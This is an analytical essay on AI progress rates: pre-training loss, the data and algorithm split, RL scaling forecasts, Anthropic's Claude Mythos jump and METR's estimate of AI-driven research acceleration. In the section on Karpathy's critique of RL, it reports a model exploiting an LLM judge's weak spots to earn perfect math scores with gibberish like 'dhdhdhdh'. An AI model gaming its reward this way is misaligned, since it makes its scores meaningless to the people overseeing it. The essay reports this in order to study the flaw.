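Every explanation except the one based purely on larger runs includes better data and algorithms, but there is disagreement about who found these improvements and when. The table lists evidence that could help decide between the explanations.

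| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Larger runs | Old and new models lie on one line when plotted against training compute |
| AI-assisted research | Loss at a fixed amount of compute falls faster as AI does more of the research |
| Better data and algorithms from human researchers | Loss at a fixed amount of compute falls, but the pace does not follow the use of AI |
| Delayed work | Internal records date many of the improvements to 2024 and 2025, and the fast fall soon ends |
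| Measurement | The break shrinks on prose, or when the loss is calculated per character |

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing each model's training compute and the date its pre-training ended. It could also train small models with each year's methods, using the same compute for each. Any fall in loss would then come only from better data and algorithms.

Companies have begun to release some of the other evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of its research AI does and how it divides its compute. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

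### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied to Pachocki on 4 December 2026. He published Anthropic's loss curve next to OpenAI's, along with the trend in Anthropic models' ECI scores. The loss falls over time at both companies.

Each company tests its models on its own code, so the loss values can't be compared between companies. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, reports that only the slopes are comparable. But the slope depends on how much of the text a model can learn to predict. If one codebase has half as much predictable structure left to learn, the same improvement in pre-training may produce half the fall in loss. Comparing each company's current rate with its own earlier rate is safer.

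Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. As a basis for limiting AI development, it has three drawbacks. It doesn't measure gains from RL, developers can change it through their training methods or the format of the test, and a limit would push them towards more RL, which may be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable.

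Larsen and colleagues also warn that unused progress would build up under a limit on loss. Researchers would keep finding better methods, and a developer could apply them all at once if it later broke the limit or the limit was relaxed. In gw's account, OpenAI's technical problems had much the same effect. Either way, outsiders would see a jump even though the research had advanced steadily.

Kaplan also states that algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Outside estimates had typically been too high. In Epoch AI's data from August 2026, every Claude model from that year scores at least 153 on the ECI, more than 15 points above GPT-4.5.

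Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it to test new ideas. A company with ten times the compute can run more experiments, or larger ones, and some of the resulting progress will look like better algorithms.

### Better data and better models

"Algorithmic progress" in this broad sense includes any change that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI describes it as a leftward shift of the whole curve of capability against compute. After a twelvefold gain in efficiency, for example, a developer needs only a twelfth of the compute for the same result. Better training data and better model design can both produce such a shift.

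Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe for building and training a model and one public text collection. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model from a research institute. The collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection whose makers used a trained classifier to select useful pages. Patel and Han then trained models using different combinations of old and new recipes and text.

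They compared these models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing them by loss would have been unfair, because models trained on different collections of text learn to predict different kinds of writing. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together that is a 44-fold gain, or slightly less than a doubling each year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

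Improvements to the recipe and to the data hardly depended on each other. Adding their separate effects together explained 88% of the variation in scores. Developers could therefore use better data without waiting for a new model design, and vice versa.

The same split may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han's largest runs used about half as much compute as GPT-1. Small models can store little, so they benefit a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large model can learn from a much wider range. Heavy filtering may even harm a large model by leaving so little text that it trains on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han also think better model design mattered mainly because it made very large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking too long. Experiments with small models can't measure that benefit, so they understate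 what model design has contributed to frontier models.

The finding still affects how to interpret OpenAI's break. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by trying different datasets and measuring the results. If data matters as much in large models as in small ones, pre-training could be among the first parts of AI research to speed up when AI does the work. Raschka similarly expects some future gains to come from unglamorous decisions, such as how much code to include in the training data.

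### Equal loss, unequal ability

The loss figures help to divide the credit between the two stages of training, because they identify finished models whose base models were about equally good. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI. These are the approximate values that oaoage takes from Kaplan's post:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
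| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI's own version of the index shows a smaller gain of about 18 points (from 129.3 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 147.1 for o3). Even that gain would have taken almost three years at the pace of the non-reasoning models. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four but scored 12 points lower than o3. Lorica notes that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from RL.

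GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. If that rate roughly holds, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one point. The other 21 points came from RL, longer reasoning and whatever else OpenAI changed after pre-training. The loss doesn't measure how much each of these contributed.

The losses of the o1 and o3 base models differ by only 0.002, so the two predicted code almost equally well. This weakens one objection to Ord's estimates, that o3 may have had a better base model. The base models could still have differed in other ways, such as in their knowledge of other subjects.

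Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called Claude 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The larger gain came with Claude 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. The smaller gain shows that post-training can also improve a model that doesn't write out long reasoning.

Two more pairs of models with similar loss come from Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart. GPT-5.2 scored about 27 points higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4 did almost three years earlier. GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4.5, which came 14 months before it. The earlier model in each pair had no reasoning training, so the gain includes the one-off benefit of adding it.

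Cases in which the base model improved while everything else stayed the same are harder to find. Between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the loss fell by roughly as much as it had between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The score rose from 153.8 to 158.6, almost exactly what the trend for reasoning models predicts for those four months. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 in between, so the improvement came in small steps rather than in a jump. In this case, faster progress in pre-training didn't visibly speed up progress in the finished models, though the scores are too uncertain to rule out a benefit of several points from the better base model.

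### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov has made a more systematic estimate for open-weight models, whose losses anyone can measure. The sample contains 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. Ivanov tested each base model on text published after every model's training data cutoff, and adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers.

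Ivanov then fitted an equation of the form

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly gain of models whose base models are equally good, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%).

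The estimate covers only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came with the first of them and describes the steady progress afterwards. It suggests that better base models and everything else contributed about equally to that progress. This is close to the split assumed earlier for the whole frontier, with 6 points a year from base models and 8 from RL and inference.

Progress at a fixed loss is an imperfect measure of progress from RL, because the division has two likely errors that work in opposite directions. Developers that can afford better base models can usually afford more RL too, so the estimated effect of lower loss may include some of the benefit of that RL. Open-weight developers often train their models on answers written by stronger models, which raises scores at a fixed loss without any new RL, as Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra showed.

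Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of AI progress. Developers would probably respond by putting more effort into RL, and nobody knows how much progress that would bring. Some results also change more when Ivanov restricts the sample, for example to models from one company, although 52% always stays within the margin of error.

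### When two gains multiply

Whether the effects of the two stages add or multiply depends partly on the scale. On the ECI, a gain of 5 points has corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Suppose that a better base model and more RL are each worth 10 points, and that a model starts with a time horizon of 30 minutes:

| | Old RL | More RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
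| Better base model | 2 hours | 8 hours |

On the index, the two gains add up to 20 points, and each stage gets half the credit. In task length the gains multiply, so the better base model adds an hour and a half if it comes first and six hours if it comes second. Crediting each improvement with the extra hours it brought therefore always favours the more recent one. A split such as Ivanov's makes sense in index points but not in hours of work.

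The stages may also strengthen each other on the index. Raschka describes pre-training as the source of a model's knowledge and post-training as the way the model gains access to it. If so, post-training helps more when the model has more knowledge. RL also needs correct attempts to reinforce. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct one 1.6% of the time. If a better base model solves it once in 100, the figure is 15%, so the same RL run has about nine times as many chances to learn from that problem. Shen and colleagues found this pattern in their chess experiments.

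OpenAI's models allow a crude test of whether this happens at the frontier. GPT-4.5, which had a better base model than GPT-4o, scored 8 points higher on Epoch AI's index, and o3, which added RL and longer reasoning, scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o. If the two effects add, a model with both should score about 155. GPT-5.5, with a base model about as good as GPT-4.5's and far more RL than GPT-4o, scored 158.6. The difference is within the margin of error, and OpenAI had also worked on RL for another year after o3. This suggests that the effects roughly add on the index, and that any stronger interaction is too small to detect with so few models.

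The interaction matters most if pre-training stops improving. If RL soon runs out of problems that a given base model can sometimes solve, progress at a fixed loss should slow, and further gains from RL would require better base models. Larsen and colleagues think it is unclear how far this is true, but they find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers.

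## Claude Mythos: a one-off jump or a faster trend

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a new family above its Opus series, but did not release it to the public. The model scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models on AECI, the company's version of the capabilities index. Observers disagreed about whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress, and later scores suggest it was both. The cause of the faster trend is harder to establish, because AI-assisted research and a late expansion of RL would affect the scores in similar ways.

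### How far above trend

Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about six months, so Mythos Preview arrived roughly four months ahead of that trend.

Anthropic also estimated how much the slope had changed, but the estimate depended on where it placed the break. With a break at Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Few models followed either date, so one high score could make the slope after the break look steep.

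Mythos Preview was less exceptional compared with the whole industry. Todd cites an outside conversion of Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, which gives the model about 161 and may be slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, which rises by 14 points a year, stood at about 159.5 that day. A score of 161 would have been little more than a month ahead of that trend and 2.5 points above the record GPT-5.4 Pro had set in March. Todd suspected that the two indices disagreed because they contained different benchmarks, but a reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic data. More likely, Anthropic had been behind its rivals, so much of its large gain went to catching up with them.

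METR estimated Claude Mythos's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours. With time horizons doubling every 131 days, a rise from 12 to 16 hours takes 54 days, and 61 days had passed, so a 16-hour horizon would be roughly on trend. A 55-hour horizon would put Mythos more than seven months ahead of trend, while an 8.5-hour horizon would be shorter than Opus 4.6's. METR's test suite had too few long tasks to show which of these figures was closest.

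### Four explanations

Todd offers four explanations for the high score. It may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have caught up with its rivals. Anthropic may have increased its training compute by an unusual amount. Its models may have learned general skills for working as agents, such as planning and correcting errors, which help with tasks of any length. Or AI tools may have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. These explanations lead to different expectations about the models that follow:

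| Explanation | What to expect from the next models |
|---|---|
| Chance or catching up | Scores return to Anthropic's old line, or stay close to the industry trend |
| Unusually large compute increase | Scores stay above the old line but rise no faster than before |
| General agentic skill | Progress keeps accelerating on long agentic tasks, with less change elsewhere |
| AI speeding up research | Progress stays fast on most measures, and speeds up further as the tools improve |

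Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance or catching up, and a large increase in compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so Todd inferred that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic trained it on the usual amount of text, training took about five times as much compute. If the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, training took about 25 times as much.

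Meta's Llama 3.1 models gained 5 to 8 index points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a fivefold increase would add 3.5 to 5.6 points and a 25-fold increase would add 7 to 11. Mythos Preview was about 5 points above Anthropic's old trend, so a larger run could explain most or all of the gap. This calculation favors the compute explanation, because the trend already includes gains from ordinary growth in compute. A high price is also weak evidence of size, since price depends partly on demand. Kaplan said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is consistent with a much larger Mythos run but doesn't confirm one.

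The reader who corrected Todd on the indices also doubted the argument from general agentic skill. A junior developer who can finish a weeks-long task alone can't necessarily plan and guide a years-long project. Long tasks may therefore need new skills as well as more of the same ones.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored close to the old trend. We would expect this if Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend because of its size. Opus 4.7's score doesn't show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before its staff could use Mythos Preview.

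A one-off jump and a faster trend become easier to tell apart with time. Six months after Mythos Preview, scores would have risen about 8 points above its score at a rate of 15.5 points a year, and more than 14 points above it at a rate of 28.8.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR collected this kind of evidence between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the investigation, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data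 gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR rejected the idea that there was only a one-off jump, largely because of unreleased models. Mowshowitz explains that the released models alone are compatible with a jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The unreleased models score too high to fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

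The data for these models came from Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the models. METR dated each unreleased model by the day when most Anthropic employees could use it. If it dated the other models by their public launch, which usually comes later, the difference would make recent progress look faster than it was. At 29 points a year, a two-month difference in dates amounts to almost 5 points.

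METR's estimate was smaller, at 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier figures were too low, the later rise would look steeper than it was, and the actual speed-up would be smaller.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed when progress began to speed up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. As Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. It also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, because METR says much of the redacted material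 had several plausible interpretations.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the overall speed-up from AI below twofold, but Brinsa reports that the company considered a larger speed-up plausible in the private version. Brinsa also reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

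### A jump and a steeper slope

A trend can jump and become steeper at the same time. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted such a line to METR's chart, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models. The line jumped at Mythos Preview and then rose 1.63 times as steeply as before. With the new slope starting ten weeks later, to give researchers time to put the model to use, it was 1.69 times as steep as the old one.

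These figures are lower than METR's 1.9 because they exclude the part of the rise attributed to the jump, which a single steeper line would include in the yearly rate. dprkay's fit is weak in a different way, because it has an extra parameter and dprkay chose both the form of the curve and the models to include after seeing the data. So the choice between 1.6 and 1.9 depends mainly on how likely a jump seemed beforehand.

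dprkay finds a jump hard to avoid because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later. If faster algorithmic progress alone had produced Mythos Preview, Anthropic must have used unusually little compute for Opus 4.7. METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule out a jump of this kind. One model can be much larger than its predecessor even if the company's compute grows no faster over the whole period.

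dprkay's line for recent Anthropic models rises by 34.8 points a year when the Mythos models are left out, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models themselves. The smaller models can't keep improving faster for long, since they would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that they were catching up through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. By autumn, Opus 5.5 was close to the Mythos line.

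Greater size can explain why Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.7, but not how Opus 5.5, presumably a smaller model, reached the Mythos line. Distillation can explain this. If that is what happened, the jump produced a second burst of progress as its benefits spread to smaller models, and part of Anthropic's fast progress over the summer was also temporary. But distillation can't explain why the Mythos line was steeper than the old trend, because the largest models have no stronger Anthropic model to learn from.

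dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The data can't confirm this. They are noisy, and dprkay notes that indices built from benchmarks may tend to produce straight lines, since developers create new benchmarks in response to better models and train models in response to new benchmarks.

### The same speed-up at different dates

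nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that has run since May 2024, answered METR's report with another explanation. On this account, the speed-up in the industry's ECI record in 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which then pulled ahead of its competitors. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. Their progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and this is visible in Epoch AI's public scores. Each company therefore sped up about twofold, once, and the industry as a whole didn't speed up fourfold.

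The industry record can hide such changes because it follows whichever company is ahead. Suppose one company speeds up from 6 to 12 points a year, and another later speeds up from 7 to 14. Once the second company takes the lead, the record's pace rises only from 12 to 14 points a year, even though that company's own pace has doubled.

Todd found a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased, even without faster growth at either company.

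nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's change should not be the speed-up from large-scale RL, arriving later than at OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with the change in 2024, because they were not yet good enough, and the change in 2025 looks similar.

The scores that oaoage takes from Kaplan's post allow a partial test. OpenAI gained 15.5 points in seven months, from 127 for GPT-4o to 142.5 for o1. Anthropic gained 10 points in eight months, from 130 for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's gain works out to 15 points a year, almost exactly its rate before the later break. Its first reasoning model therefore brought no lasting change in the company's trend, as nostalgebraist says.

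But this also shows that adding RL on reasoning was not enough to speed up Anthropic's progress. nostalgebraist's explanation depends on a second, larger expansion of RL in late 2025. METR's finding about training compute doesn't exclude such an expansion, since a company can move compute from pre-training to RL without increasing the total. Anthropic has not published how much RL each model had, so readers can't check whether this happened. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw Anthropic's compute for each stage of training, so it could have checked.

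OpenAI's record partly supports nostalgebraist's view. OpenAI also had strong coding agents in 2026, so AI assistance should have sped up its progress too. Its pre-training loss began to fall faster that February, but the finished models it released through July stayed close to the existing ECI trend. One possible reply is that Anthropic had better agents or used them more effectively, but the public scores can't show this.

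METR's account is compatible with both large-scale RL and AI assistance as causes. RL could have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance could have become the main cause by autumn 2026. dprkay notes that one Anthropic researcher quoted by METR preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted, and that two of the eleven quoted researchers mentioned hiring. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress having become easier, for example because of RL, rather than to more research effort.

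If a late expansion of RL is the main cause, progress should continue at a steady, faster rate, then slow once RL takes up most of the training budget. dprkay thinks RL's share is already very high and may be impossible to double again. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, each better model should help build the next one sooner, and the trend should keep getting steeper. The rise in the estimates from 1.7 to 1.9 times fits that pattern, but it is far smaller than their uncertainty.

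### How much AI could speed up research

For AI assistance to double Anthropic's overall progress, it has to speed up the work of researchers by much more than a factor of two. They also need compute to test their ideas, and part of the progress comes from larger training runs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates the effect in two steps:

1. Research progress speeds up by L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is the speed-up of researchers' work and C is the increase in compute for experiments.
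2. Better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for one third, so overall progress speeds up by 2/3 × (the result of step 1) + 1/3.

With no extra compute for experiments, C is 1, and the formula gives these results:

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.75 times |
| 5.3 times | 2 times |
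| 12 times | 2.9 times |

The result depends heavily on the exponent. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for researchers' work, and with these a fourfold speed-up makes overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic's estimate was much lower. It thought doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it saw with Mythos Preview.

That gain was about fourfold, according to a survey of Anthropic's technical staff. Redwood Research estimated the gain at about 1.55-fold. Todd was also sceptical, because an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and imprecise questions. More objective measures have problems too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers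 contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

If the lower estimates are right, AI assistance is unlikely to have caused the Mythos jump. Researchers built Mythos Preview with the help of earlier, weaker models, and even a 1.2-fold speed-up would produce less than two and a half months of progress in two months, not six. Anthropic also interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

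The estimates for autumn are much higher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress from AI alone. By Redwood Research's formula, this requires researchers to work about 3.7 times as fast. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require them to work perhaps ten times as fast. Faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models.

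Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Such a speed-up would require AI to have gone from a minor help in spring to the main cause of faster progress in autumn. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Until Anthropic publishes more of the evidence, the faster trend is much better established than its cause.

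## Forecasts that reinforcement learning would bring only slow gains

In 2025, before the debate about Anthropic, several researchers predicted that progress across the AI industry would slow once RL took up most of the training budget. They thought reasoning models had improved quickly because RL started from almost no compute, which made it easy to scale up, and that this growth could not last. Developers keep most figures on RL compute secret, so the claim about compute is hard to check. But AI progress as a whole had not slowed by November 2026.

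### The argument for slow gains

The argument combines four claims, which different people made separately:

1. RL gains grow only with the logarithm of compute. Ord, Epoch AI and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research all expected roughly this.
2. RL compute would soon match pre-training compute, and could then grow only as fast as total training compute. Epoch AI and Ord both argued this.
3. RL improves one subject at a time, and mainly subjects in which a computer can check the answers. Ord guessed that RL teaches narrow skills, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explained why it is hard to use without a reliable check.
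4. Pre-training would not return to its old pace. Ord wrote in November 2025 that it had "stalled", and Greenblatt thought its returns had probably fallen.

Pre-training follows a similar curve, so the speed of progress depends on how fast developers can increase compute. OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. A year at that pace would bring three tenfold increases, while a year of fourfold growth would bring only 0.6 of one. If each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, slowing to fourfold growth would cut the yearly gain from RL compute by 80%.

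The conclusion also holds only if better algorithms and data don't make up for slower growth in compute. Epoch AI noted at the time that most of the progress in reasoning models might have come from such improvements, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slowed.

### Karpathy's objection to RL

Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, criticised reinforcement learning (RL) as a method rather than its budget. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, he called RL "terrible", though better than the earlier approach of imitating human examples. His main complaint, which he described as "sucking supervision through a straw", was that RL spreads credit evenly across an attempt, including its wrong turns.

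An obvious remedy is to score each step as the model works, but it is hard to decide automatically how much a partial solution is worth. Developers have tried using another language model as the judge. Karpathy said that this works only briefly, perhaps for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000, because a judge with billions of parameters has weak spots and the model being trained learns to exploit them. In one example, a model's reward on mathematics problems suddenly jumped to a perfect score. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", and the judge rated them as certainly correct. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the new judge will have other weak spots.

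This problem is most serious for work that can't be checked automatically. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, reported in 2025 that people called designing rewards for broader tasks a "dark art".

Karpathy still expected large improvements after perhaps three to five more major changes to the algorithms. He thought it would take about a decade to build agents that could work like an employee or an intern. He based that figure on his general experience of how AI predictions turn out, not on the weaknesses of RL.

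### What the forecasters expected

Epoch AI based its 2025 forecast on DeepSeek-R1. It estimated that R1's RL training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and that the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, a gap of a little over two orders of magnitude. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in 7 to 11 months. Epoch AI therefore expected RL compute to catch up with the largest runs "perhaps within a year", and then to grow about fourfold a year. It said only that progress in reasoning models "may" slow after that.

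Epoch AI also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had written in January 2025 that raising RL spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough to produce huge gains. He added that companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. This supports the view that RL spending started very low, although Amodei did not say which models the figures were for.

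Greenblatt's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, May 2025) started from a very different guess, that o3's RL used about as much compute as GPT-4's pre-training. That left room for about 30 times more RL on existing hardware, an increase that would take only six months at the pace between o1 and o3. Greenblatt expected fairly smooth, log-linear gains on tasks such as software engineering for at least two or three more orders of magnitude of RL compute. Existing hardware covered only one and a half, so the rest would have to wait for larger data centres or more efficient training. Greenblatt also thought progress might slow once RL had used up the spare compute, but left this as an open question.

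Ord expected "another jump or two" in reasoning ability from a further 10- or 100-fold increase in RL compute before cheap scaling ended. He also said that developers might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. He gave no date or rate for overall AI progress, so his forecast is mainly about the gains from additional compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, gave a more formal version of the link between compute and progress, covering all training and research. Their model has two parts:

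- Y = F(A × C), where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms.
- The growth of A depends on the compute used for experiments, and slows as good ideas become harder to find.

METR's time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at a steady exponential rate. Whitfill and colleagues show that, in their model, this makes the growth rate of the time horizon proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth halves, a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months. OpenAI's spending projections imply slower compute growth from about 2028. With that slowdown, models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

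Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top of the range. The more important assumption is that compute, not labour, limits research. That assumption rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed supply of chips.

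### The case for a jump

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), by contrast, expected more RL to bring a jump, as larger pre-training runs had with GPT-3. They wrote *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* for Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments. An environment consists of tasks, the software in which the model works, and a program that scores the results.

Barnett and colleagues agreed that RL at the time taught narrow skills that often failed outside the training tasks, but they attributed this to the small number of training environments. They predicted that RL across thousands of varied environments would bring a change similar to the one GPT-3 brought, after which language models no longer needed separate training for each task.

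Barnett and colleagues estimated the amount of training this would require by how long people would need to do the same tasks. DeepSeek had trained R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which is about six years of human work at five minutes per problem. Matching a leading pre-training budget would take about 1,000 times as much RL compute. If developers reused each task as often as DeepSeek had, they would need about 6,000 years of tasks. Barnett and colleagues rounded this to 10,000 years, about the effort that went into Windows Server 2008.

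To produce so many tasks, Barnett and colleagues proposed replication training, in which a model must write a program that behaves identically to an existing one, given a detailed description of it. A computer can check the result against the original program's outputs. They acknowledged that thorough tests are hard to write and that few programmers spend most of their time copying software. They also doubted that this training would teach high-level management or planning outside software. They had a business interest in the forecast through Mechanize, but their diagnosis can be tested.

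In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, September 2025), Greenblatt argued against this kind of jump. Developers had been improving their environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already included gains from better environments. Further improvements would help continue that trend but would not necessarily make it steeper. Insiders see many advances as large enough to break a trend, but the trend is the combined result of such advances.

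Greenblatt also considered the possibility that developers were badly mismanaging their training runs and would soon fix them. Greenblatt estimated that even a fix as useful as quadrupling compute would bring only about half a year of progress, and found a larger effect hard to imagine. A lack of money was unlikely to prevent gradual improvement, since a billion dollars would buy a million training environments at $1,000 each, but Greenblatt saw no reason for the benefits to arrive all at once.

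### What happened to RL compute

The table scores each forecast against what was known by November 2026.

| Forecast | RL training | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Parity with pre-training shown only for Grok 4; later growth unknown | The possible slowdown did not appear |
| Greenblatt | Use of the spare compute unknown | Smooth, but probably faster than expected |
| Ord | Further increase of 10 to 100 times unknown | Large total gain, in small steps |
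| Barnett and colleagues | More varied environments; amount of training unknown | Broader abilities, but no clear jump in generality |

According to xAI's own chart, Grok 4 reached parity between RL and pre-training compute well within Epoch AI's time limit, but no other leading developer has published its ratio. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* states that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and credits 18 months of gains to post-training and more RL. The almost equal pre-training losses of o1 and o3 fit this account but don't show how much RL either model had. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP sets an upper limit on their RL compute but doesn't give RL's share.

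The companies that sell environments don't always know whether a customer uses them for RL or to collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate those. One founder told Epoch AI that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer imitation, because large-scale RL is hard to run.

Without these figures, the same benchmark scores fit two accounts. RL compute may have grown another hundredfold after GPT-5 with returns as poor as Ord estimated, while better algorithms and base models produced most of the progress. Or RL compute may have reached its limit early and grown only a fewfold, with much better returns. To decide between them, researchers would need each model's RL compute and some measure of how much RL methods had improved.

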